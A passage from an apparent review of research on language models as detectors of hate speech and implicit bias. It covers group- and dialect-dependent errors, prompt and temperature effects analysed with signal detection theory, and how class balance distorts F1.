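The results for harmless sentences were more reassuring. On short, clear sentences, at least, these models no longer react much to the bare mention of a minority, and their remaining false alarms come more from misjudging the speaker's intent. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. This gap is weak evidence of the overreaction that Zhang and colleagues described, because 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people were on slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it, whichever group they concerned.

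Other models also apply uneven standards, and to groups other than women. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate how hateful a comment about each of 14 target groups had to be before each language model labelled it hateful. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, this threshold differed significantly from what the model's general strictness would predict. Most models had a lower threshold than expected for comments about Jewish people. For comments about Black people, the threshold was generally higher than expected in the more capable models and lower in the less capable ones.

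### Supplying the missing knowledge

Detectors may miss implicit prejudice because they lack background knowledge. To supply it, Brook and Markov asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a short, neutral explanation of each tweet in Latent Hatred, without telling it that the task was to find hate speech. They then gave the tweet and the explanation to a small classifier, which was trained on the dataset's labels.

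The explanations raised the small classifier's macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Adding descriptions from Wikipedia lowered it to 0.70, probably because searching for names in a tweet often returns irrelevant articles. Gemini scored 0.70 when asked directly whether the tweets were hateful, so the small classifier may do better mostly because it learned the annotators' habits.

With the explanations, the classifier did modestly better overall, but it missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without them and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had passed. Some of the new misses were short, openly violent posts, which a long, calm explanation seems to have outweighed. The classifier made the opposite error on the groyper post, where it attributed the hateful ideas mentioned in the explanation to the writer. In both cases, the verdict could be wrong even when the added facts were accurate, because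 knowing what a word refers to isn't enough to tell how the writer is using it.

Wang, Tao and colleagues tried to match the help to the text. Their system first sorts posts into three types:

- "shallow" posts, whose meaning is on the surface
- "targeted" posts, which hide the group or event they refer to
- "context-dependent" posts, whose intent is unclear without more information

A small model handles the shallow posts alone. For targeted posts, GPT-4 first explains what the post refers to, and a small model then judges the post with that explanation. For context-dependent posts, GPT-4 infers the missing situation using a list of rules that the system revised after making mistakes in training.

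The system's accuracy was 69.6% on Latent Hatred, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 alone, and 82.3% on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, compared with 75.4%. The researchers also swapped methods to measure what each contributed. On Latent Hatred's targeted posts, adding the explanations and extra rounds of training raised accuracy from 60.4% with the small model alone to 81.2%. Accuracy on the context-dependent posts rose less, from 60.4% to 68.1%. The smaller gain makes sense because a model can look up or recall a historical reference, but has to infer a conversation that isn't in its input.

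However, sorting the posts did not always improve accuracy. The slow method meant for context-dependent posts also did better than the small model on the English shallow posts from Latent Hatred, scoring 71.0% against 63.7%. The small model's advantage there is speed. Its difficulty with these supposedly easy posts suggests that the surface of a Latent Hatred tweet is less clear than the name "shallow" implies.

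### Names, dialect and errors that differ by group

The group a text is about affects how models label it, and so does the group its writer or main character belongs to, when the text reveals it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected more than 4 million judgments.

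One experiment used 211 short biographical texts and 200 first names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person described, such as whether the person was aggressive or intelligent. Each comparison was a matched pair of texts that differed only in the name. The result is the share of "yes" answers with a minority name minus the share with a White name.

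Many of the gaps followed familiar stereotypes. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, and 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, while 18 rated them as less confident. But the gaps were small. The average gap for Black names and aggression was 0.012, or about one extra "yes" per 100 texts, and only one model's gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across the whole experiment, 116 of 2,964 gaps were significant. The agreement among models is striking, but less so than if they were independent, since they were probably trained on much of the same text.

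Dialect had far larger effects. To test it, Törnberg wrote 35 short texts, each with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

| Question | Average gap (African American minus Standard) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Written by an educated speaker? | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
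| Hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The gap for professional tone is the largest but also the easiest to dispute. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for it, but one could argue that professionalism is a matter of convention and that many employers do expect the standard dialect, however unfairly. That argument doesn't work for anger and toxicity, because both messages in each pair had the same content. These two gaps matter most for a detector, though their exact size is uncertain because they rest on only 20 pairs of messages.

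Stereotypes like these can produce uneven errors even when a detector applies the same rule to everyone. For example, a detector might score each message's hostility from 0 to 10 and flag anything that scores at least 7. Among harmless messages in the standard dialect, 5% score 7 or more and another 6% score exactly 6. If using another dialect raises every score by one point, the messages at 6 move up to 7, and the detector wrongly flags 11% of harmless messages in that dialect, more than twice the rate for the standard one.

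A stereotype about the people a text describes can cause misses instead. "She got emotional in the meeting" may be an accurate report or a way to dismiss a woman's argument. If a model has learned in training to treat the link between women and emotion as ordinary, it may not flag the sentence. There is less evidence for this explanation. Törnberg measured how models describe people, but did not test whether the same models overlook stereotypes in other people's writing. The explanation could account for the misses that Wang and Song found for women, but so could others.

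One proposed fix is to tell the model to treat all groups alike. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, inserted the names of different groups into hateful sentence templates and measured how much the model's scores varied. In one example, the same sentence got 0.88 for Black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for White people. When the scores vary too much, their system sends the model a second prompt telling it to judge only the wording and keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. In the example, the new scores were between 0.71 and 0.73.

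The gaps shrank drastically, but the prompt included an instruction to shrink them. Ren and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, and did not measure whether the new scores were more accurate than the old ones. For implicit bias, equal scores can be wrong. Telling Black people to go back to the cotton fields is a reference to slavery, while saying the same to accountants makes little sense. Calling a colleague "so articulate" can be a plain compliment, or it can hint that the speaker expected less from someone of that race. Swapping groups is a fair test only when the swap doesn't change the meaning, which is often true of open insults and much less often of insinuations.

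### Seven systems, identical sentences

A site's choice of detector matters a great deal. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, which only screen content, and Google's Perspective API, an older and widely used toxicity scorer.

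The test sentences follow a factorial design, combining every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the others. Each hostile sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and continues with one of 54 hostile phrases. It may then add one of 70 endings that incite hostility or violence. Counting "no ending" as another option, this gives 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 hostile sentences. (The paper mentions 55 phrases, but only 54 fits its total.) Positive and neutral sentences brought the number to over 1.3 million. Since every group appears with every phrase, a difference in average scores between groups can't come from harsher wording about one of them.

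Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average score across all hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. Some of this difference is because some systems are stricter overall, but strictness alone can't explain why the order of the systems changes from group to group.

| System | Average score, sentences about "woke people" | Average score, sentences about Christians |
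|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest scores in the table for one group and the second highest for the other, although the hostile phrases were the same.

For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of scores across the seven systems was above 0.2. Scores varied most for groups defined by education, class or shared interests, such as animal rights activists, and least for those defined by sexual orientation, race or gender. Laws and platform rules mention sexual orientation, race and gender far more often, which probably explains why developers' systems agree more about these groups.

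Two systems can give a sentence different scores and still classify it the same way, because each has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes estimated these thresholds by comparing scores with yes-or-no verdicts. The threshold was about 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 for Mistral's, so a sentence with a score of 0.5 would count as hate speech under OpenAI's threshold but not under Mistral's.

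The decision point also varied by group in the general language models. Mistral Large began flagging at around 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. For some slurs, the estimates for Claude and GPT-4o were close to zero, probably because the models flagged nearly every sentence containing them, which left no boundary to estimate.

Scores differed most for sentences whose words and tone conflict. For positive sentences containing racial slurs against Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while those from OpenAI's endpoint were between 0.018 and 0.142. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.03 on OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes count the high score as a false alarm because the sentence is positive. That seems doubtful, because calling Klan members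 great people conveys something about the people they attack. Of all the sentences in the study, this one comes closest to implicit bias.

The study has no human labels for its sentences, so it shows that the systems differ but not which is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers have begun comparing the systems' scores with human judgments.

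### Training data, safety tuning and policy

At least three things could cause these differences. The first is training data, from which a model learns associations between words, groups and attitudes. The second is safety tuning, further training in which developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and avoiding offensive answers. The third is the policy, the rule about what to flag, which either the developer builds in or the user writes into the prompt.

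When nearly all models make the same errors, the training data is a likely cause. Törnberg found the dialect gaps in models from the United States, Europe and China, whose developers have different policies but presumably train on much of the same internet text. Wang and Song note that a 2021 study had already found more misses for women in a much older kind of classifier. Shared training data helps explain why models make the same mistakes, but not why they disagree.

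All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with White names, although human employers often give applicants with minority names fewer callbacks. Safety tuning probably explains this difference. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against the form of discrimination that journalists and researchers check most often, and overcorrected. The penalty for dialect, which is harder to spot, remained. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of results, since nobody compared the same models before and after tuning.

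Tuning can also remove data from a study. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, and three of the models Törnberg tested gave no usable answer to between 18% and 30% of the name questions, largely because of safety filters. A published average then covers only the texts that the model judged.

Policy is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can change it in the prompt. Wang and Song ran their templates again with HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4 then missed more hateful sentences about immigrants, and its explanations cited the omission. Its excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The excess for women, whom the definition does cover, went from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. Hy4's errors about immigrants therefore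 depended heavily on policy, while its errors about women come from the data or the tuning, and a better definition is unlikely to be enough to fix them.

In the comparison of seven systems, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so each relied on whatever concept it had learned in training. Perspective scores toxicity, which is somewhat different from hate speech. The wording of the prompt did not cause the disagreement. In a trial with ten prompts and 1,000 sentences, each language model's results were highly consistent across prompts (an alpha above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another.

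That stability may not extend to implicit bias. The sentences in the study are synthetic, and most are blunt. In "All [group] are animals", for example, the group and the claim are both explicit, so a model has nothing to infer. The systems still disagreed, and the likely reasons are differences in strictness and policy. With an insinuation, models could also disagree because some miss the reference or take the remark as a joke.

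Detectors might also agree more about insinuations by all missing them. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In Wang and Song's test, all four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. Twenty-four of these were insults or threats against individuals or groups that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage". The models agreed because they used a broader definition of hate speech than the test did, and a majority vote among them would have repeated the error every time.

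## How wording, examples and settings move the success rate

Different systems disagree about identical sentences, and a single model can give opposite answers about the same text when only the request changes. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) measured how much changing the request affects the answers of two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The "3B" and "8B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

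The test used 3,643 hospital notes about patients who had suffered a complication such as a fall or an infection. Annotators had labelled 1,783 of the notes as stigmatizing and the other 1,860 as not stigmatizing. In the paraphrased examples, "refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders" counts as stigmatizing and "declined the procedure" does not.

The prompt told the model to answer "S" if the text contained stigmatizing language and "N" if it didn't, without defining "stigmatizing". In half of the runs, the prompt also included six other notes with their correct labels, three of each kind. Xavier and colleagues tried every combination of model, prompt and three temperatures, which makes 12 settings. These are the results at the lowest temperature, 0.25:

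| Model | Examples in the prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 2.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% |
| 3B | Six | 28.9% | 5.8% | 62.3% |
| 8B | None | 15.2% | 1.7% | 57.6% |
| 8B | Six | 94.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% |

The last row has a higher hit rate than the first, but in that setting the model also flagged more than half of the harmless notes. We can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the examples helped the 8B model recognise stigmatizing language or just made it answer "S" more often.

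### Separating discriminability from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, was developed for this problem. It assumes that each text gives the detector some amount of evidence for bias. Biased texts give more on average, but the amounts vary enough that some harmless notes look more biased than some stigmatizing ones. On a graph, the amounts for biased and harmless texts form two overlapping bell curves. The threshold is a vertical line through them, and the detector flags the texts to its right.

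The hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the line falls. The calculation uses a function called z, which takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that share of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1, and z(97.7%) is about 2.

Let the unbiased texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the biased texts have an equally wide curve centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If the threshold is at t, the false alarm rate is the share of the unbiased curve above t, so t = −z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of the biased curve above t, so t = d′ − z(hit rate). Setting the two equal gives the discriminability:

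d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, or t − d′/2:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means that the detector can't tell the groups apart at all. A positive c means that it is reluctant to flag, and a negative c that it flags readily. For the 8B model at temperature 0.25, the numbers are:

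| Prompt | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −1.03 | −2.13 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| Six examples | 1.56 | 0.07 | 1.49 | −0.81 |

Discriminability improved with examples. In a random pair of one stigmatizing and one harmless note, the stigmatizing one would give more evidence of bias about 78% of the time without examples and about 85% with them. But the threshold moved much further, from well above the midpoint to well below it.

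By a rough estimate from the formulas, most of the apparent gain came from the moved threshold. If d′ had stayed at 1.10 and the threshold had moved until the false alarm rate was 52.6%, the hit rate would have risen from 15% to 88%. If d′ had risen to 1.49 while the false alarm rate stayed at 1.7%, the hit rate would have reached only 26%.

Accuracy is misleading here too. If its threshold had been at the midpoint, the 8B model without examples would have been right about 71% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 12 settings. At temperature 0.75, the 3B model with examples and the 8B model without them both had a d′ of 1.04, but their accuracies were 65.1% and 58.7%.

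Xavier and colleagues also found that accuracy, pooled over all the settings, was 69.4% for emergency department notes and 55.8% for plan-of-care notes. They suggest that differences in language and structure may explain the gap, but their counts point to a difference in how many of the notes were stigmatizing. The pooled hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.73 for both kinds of note, so the detectors distinguished stigmatizing notes from the others about equally well in each. Sixty percent of the plan-of-care notes were stigmatizing, compared with 33% of the emergency notes, and detectors that mostly answer "N" will be wrong more often where more of the notes are stigmatizing.

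### How far to trust d′

Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Xavier and colleagues recorded only the letter each model returned, so each setting has one pair of rates, which is not enough to check the assumption. If the curve for harmless notes were about 18% wider than the other, a single pair of curves would fit both of the 8B model's results, and the examples would have changed only the threshold.

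The error could also go the other way. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions, with correct answers as the signal, and found that the signal curve was wider. If the same held here, the harmless curve would be narrower than the stigmatizing one. If it were 0.7 times as wide, moving the threshold alone would raise the 8B model's hit rate from 15% to 69%. At 0.52 times, the most extreme ratio Cacioli found, the hit rate would rise to about 54%. The moved threshold would still explain at least half of the gain, but better discriminability would explain more of it than the simple formulas suggest.

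Having few false alarms also makes d′ unstable. The 3B model without examples raised only six false alarms at the lowest temperature, which gives a d′ of 0.66. Three would have given 0.88, and twelve 0.43. With none, d′ would be infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms before calculating it.

Label errors have the same effect. Without examples, the 8B model raised 31 false alarms. Suppose the annotators had missed that 15 of those notes were stigmatizing. Correcting the labels would raise d′ from 1.10 to about 1.38. With examples, d′ would barely change, from 1.49 to about 1.51, assuming the model flagged the same 15 notes. The improvement in d′ from adding examples would therefore shrink from 0.39 to about 0.13.

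Recording how strongly the model leans towards each answer can give firmer estimates, because it shows the hit and false alarm rates at every possible threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Xavier and colleagues recommend something similar for future work.

### Why six examples can move the threshold so far

The examples may have shown the model what the annotators meant by "stigmatizing". A model that applied the word only to insults would answer "N" to almost every note in a hospital archive, and an example containing "refused to cooperate" and marked "S" would correct that. If so, the lower threshold partly reflects a better understanding of the task, though the 979 false alarms suggest that the model overcorrected.

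Half of the examples were stigmatizing, which also gave the models a hint about the base rate. *Represented but misread* uses a sentence stating the share of AI-written texts to shift the threshold without affecting discriminability. Nobody has tested whether five harmless notes and one stigmatizing note would have moved the Llama models less.

A third possibility is that a model prefers a particular word or letter for reasons unrelated to bias. The criterion includes any preference for one answer over another. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then reversed the question so that "No" meant using the tool. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the apparent reluctance to act was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". Xavier and colleagues didn't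 swap their letters, so some of the 3B model's extreme caution could be a preference for "N".

Examples sometimes have smaller effects. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether a hospital sentence conveyed stigmatization, four examples of each kind lowered F1 slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, and sixteen raised it to 0.86. The model's hit rate was already 80% without examples, against 15% for the similar model in Xavier's study. Chen's sentences were short and each contained a suspicious word, while Xavier's model had to search whole notes.

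Better instructions helped about as much as those sixteen examples. A prompt that named the suspicious word and listed five forms of stigma, such as questioning the patient's credibility, raised the hit rate to 87% and F1 to 0.85 without any examples. It is hard to say whether this came from a change in the threshold or in discriminability, because the accuracies Chen and colleagues report are inconsistent with their precision and hit rates, which leaves the false alarm rate uncertain.

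Vague prompts cause some of the sensitivity to wording. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with ones that stated the task and the permitted answers, using ten versions of each. Their models included Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy was 20 to 30% with minimal prompts and 2 to 3% with clear ones. Clear prompts helped less consistently when the models classified texts, and adding two examples per category was the most reliable remedy. Xavier's prompt stated the task and the permitted answers but didn't define "stigmatizing", which is the hardest part.

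In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave models 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves, and asked whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but the result is a reason not to judge a prompt by how sensible the model's explanations sound.

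The choice of examples also affects the success rate. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a system that picks examples for each text instead of using a fixed set. The system beat other few-shot methods on Latent Hatred. Xavier and colleagues used whichever labelled notes came before the current one in a shuffled list as their examples, and did not test other choices or orders.

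### What temperature does

Temperature had much smaller effects than examples. The table gives each rate at temperatures 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in that order.

| Setting | Hit rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no examples | 2.0, 3.1, 4.0 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.66, 0.59, 0.57 |
| 3B, six examples | 28.9, 34.8, 38.2 | 5.8, 7.6, 9.0 | 1.02, 1.04, 1.04 |
| 8B, no examples | 15.2, 17.7, 18.2 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.6 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.04 |
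| 8B, six examples | 94.1, 93.5, 90.8 | 52.6, 52.2, 52.2 | 1.49, 1.46, 1.27 |

The d′ values don't support Xavier and colleagues' conclusion that small models benefit from a higher temperature because the extra "creativity" makes up for their limited understanding. With examples, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.1%, but its discriminability (d′) hardly changed.

A simpler explanation is that raising the temperature moves the chance of each answer towards 50%. The model gives "S" and "N" a score each before it answers. If the score for "N" is higher by g, and other answers are negligible, the chance of getting "S" at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)). For g = 1, that chance is about 2% at a temperature of 0.25 and 21% at 0.75. All eight series of rates in the table move towards 50%, as this predicts. When a model almost always answers "N", a little randomness produces more hits,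 and accuracy improves because the threshold was so badly placed. For the 8B model with examples, the same randomness turns some hits into misses.

Cacioli found that a higher temperature shifted the threshold and also increased measured discriminability, meaning how well the models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Those models wrote out answers to trivia questions, and the higher temperature changed the answers and accuracy fell. The finding therefore does not carry over directly to a detector that returns one letter.

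The smaller differences in the table may be partly luck, since Xavier and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also tried a reasoning model, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, on 300 of the notes. Its best accuracy was about 60%. Without its hit and false alarm rates, we can't tell whether it was worse at recognising bias or had a poorly placed threshold.

### How an 8B model reached 97%

Another study of hospital notes reports much better results. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and got an accuracy of 97.2%. A change of threshold can't explain the gap, because with a d′ of 1.49 and equal numbers of biased and unbiased texts, even the best threshold gives an accuracy of only 77%. An accuracy of 97.2% requires a d′ of about 3.8 if the two kinds of error are equally common.

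The biggest difference is in the labels. Sethi and colleagues looked only for stigmatizing language about addiction in intensive care notes. They searched about 2 million notes for terms from a list inspired by US National Institute on Drug Abuse guidelines, and found 42,641 notes with at least one. After a partly manual review, they labelled 38,552 of these as stigmatizing and 4,089 as harmless, such as a note about a "junky" cough. They took the rest of the harmless notes from those that contained none of the terms.

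As a result, the presence of a listed term predicts the label for about 95% of the 77,104 notes. The baseline keyword search did far worse, with a macro F1 of 0.68, possibly because it compared single words with the list and so missed phrases. The most common terms were "etoh abuse" (EtOH is shorthand for alcohol) and "alcohol abuse", followed by "alcoholic cirrhosis", which many doctors would regard as an ordinary diagnosis. Spotting these terms takes much less inference than working out whether "refused" is a judgment or a fact.

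Xavier and colleagues hold that quotation marks can signal a clinician's doubt about the patient, whereas Sethi and colleagues hold that they can make a note harmless, because a quoted phrase such as "stinking drunk" may be the patient's own description.

Training also mattered, but Sethi's task was easier than Xavier's to begin with. Without any training or guidelines, Llama 3 8B had a macro F1 of roughly 0.84 on Sethi's notes, compared with 0.48 calculated from the counts for Xavier's 8B model without examples. Adding the guidelines to the prompt raised Sethi's figure to 0.89, and fine-tuning on about 54,000 labelled notes raised it to 0.97.

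Splitting long notes into chunks may also have shifted the threshold for flagging them. For the versions without fine-tuning, Sethi and colleagues used chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and flagged the whole note if the model flagged any chunk. If a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags almost 10% of harmless notes with two chunks and about 14% of those with three.

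The better test is a harder subset in which every note contained a listed term, so the model had to judge how the writer used it. The fine-tuned model's macro F1 was 0.90 there, while the version with guidelines in the prompt fell to 0.69. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about context, or at least about how these annotators judged it. The 97.2% mostly measures how well the model learned a rule about addiction vocabulary, and is weak evidence of how it would do on Xavier's notes.

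### The same pattern in safety instructions

The largest test of prompts that separates d′ from c comes from a neighbouring field, LLM safety. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how 13 models decide whether to refuse a request. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

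The 72 system prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Within each family, the prompts ranged from vague instructions ("Be safety-first when responding") to explicit rules with a fallback for unclear cases.

The average criterion (c) was 0.55 with the "answer" prompts and 0.30 with the "refuse" prompts, and every model showed this drop. Average d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across the prompt families. Prompt family explained about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and had no reliable effect on d′.

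The shift in Xavier's study was almost ten times as large as the one between "answer" and "refuse" prompts. At a d′ of about 2.4, the smaller shift raises the hit rate from roughly 74% to 81% and the false alarm rate from 4% to 7%. The Llama results are extreme by comparison.

The pattern only partly carries over to implicit bias. Telling a model to prioritise refusals is close to telling it to lower its threshold, so we would expect the threshold to move. The prompts contained no labelled examples and gave the model little new information about which requests are harmful. A prompt for detecting implicit bias can supply information the model lacks, such as the meaning of a coded reference or what the annotators count as stigma, and this could raise d′. In Xavier's study, the examples raised d′ by 0.39, more than the gap between any two prompt families here.

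The measurements have weaknesses too. A small language model classified the responses without seeing the requests. A human rater checked 105 of the responses and agreed with the final label for 69% of them. The results for the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from only 28 to 30 requests each. The finding about thresholds still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis without these three models.

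### Do stronger models still depend on the prompt?

Xavier's models were small and old, and there is decent evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray characters and rewordings to multiple-choice questions without changing the right answers. The average gap between the best and worst versions was 12.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, 5.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. *RoParQ* (2025) also found that larger models generally gave more consistent answers to reworded questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas about whether to start by helping a living being or saving an object, and found no reliable shift in four models.

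The trend isn't uniform. On reworded questions alone, GPT-5's gap was 5.7 points, larger than the 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that, among much older models, the spread across prompts was slightly larger for Llama 2 70B than for Llama 2 7B. Dong and colleagues found that discriminability rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral.

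The most worrying results for yes-or-no detectors come from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A consistent model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". Huang scored departures from this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, mostly because it favoured the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored near 0, but a test with neutral labels showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever word or symbol stood for it. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small biases on all the measures. Newer or larger models were not consistently better.

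Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so they leave more room for such influences than factual questions do. Signal detection theory shows why a prompt's effect can also depend on how hard the texts are to judge. Suppose a new prompt raises the threshold by 0.5 from the midpoint. With a d′ of 4, the hit rate drops from 98% to 93%, which is easy to overlook. With a d′ of 1.5, the same shift lowers it from 77% to 60%. A strong model can therefore look insensitive to prompts on easy texts, where almost all the evidence lies far from the threshold, and still be sensitive on hard ones. Insinuations are more likely to be hard to judge than open insults are.

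Direct evidence on how prompts affect the detection of implicit bias is lacking. A direct test would run a current frontier model on a set of subtle texts with several prompts and report hit and false alarm rates for each prompt. Tests of recent models on hate speech tend to report a single result. For example, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives precision and recall for GPT-5.1 in a zero-shot test, because the model returned labels and not scores. Such a pair of figures gives one point on the detector's curve, and a different prompt could produce a different point.

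## How class balance and the choice of metric distort scores

Ranking detectors on two numbers at once is hard, so most comparisons combine the hit rate and precision into a single score, F1. F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of test texts that are biased. In the benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues, the base rate is so high that a program that always answers "biased" would get a higher F1 than every model they prompted without examples.

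### Twelve datasets in one benchmark

Majumdar and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could audit the text that developers use to train other models. They combined 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. Four of the datasets contain hate speech, including Latent Hatred, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen. Five contain stereotypes, and three contain sentences that link a gender to an occupation. A detector had to name which of nine characteristics a text targeted, if any: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. A text with no target counted as unbiased.

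They gave four general models a prompt that defined each kind of bias and included zero, five or ten labelled examples. They did the same with Llama Guard 3, a guard model trained to screen prompts and outputs for harmful content. They also fine-tuned smaller and older models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2) on part of the collection. The prompted models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but the arithmetic in the rest of this section applies to any detector.

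The fine-tuned models did best. DeBERTa-v2-XL had an F1 of 0.94, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 23%. RoBERTa-base, the smallest model in the study, had an F1 of 0.92 and took 13 milliseconds per text. Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples had an F1 of 0.89 and took 591 milliseconds per text.

Examples helped the prompted models much only when they resembled the text being classified. Ten similar examples raised Llama 70B's F1 from 0.83 to 0.89, while ten random ones raised it to 0.84. The share of texts for which the model named exactly the right targets rose from 28% to 65% with similar examples, and to 29% with random ones. Similar examples probably often came from the same dataset as the text, so the model may have learned from them how that dataset was labelled as well as what bias looks like.

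Overall scores don't show how much detection varies with the characteristic the bias concerns. Without examples, Llama 70B's miss rate was 43 percentage points higher for the characteristic it handled worst than for the one it handled best. Ten examples cut this gap to 27 points, and the best fine-tuned models had a gap of about 20 points. Among the fine-tuned models, F1 was consistently lowest for bias about nationality.

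About 12% of the biased texts target more than one characteristic, as a racist joke about women does. Without examples, Llama 70B's miss rate on texts about both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 74 percentage points from its rate on texts about only one of them. With ten examples, the difference fell to 16 points. The fine-tuned models did not keep their lead on this measure, as the difference was 28 points for DeBERTa-v2-XL and 44 for RoBERTa-large. These figures measure whether a model names the targets, so a model can miss one of two groups and still flag the text as biased.

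### The detector that always answers "biased"

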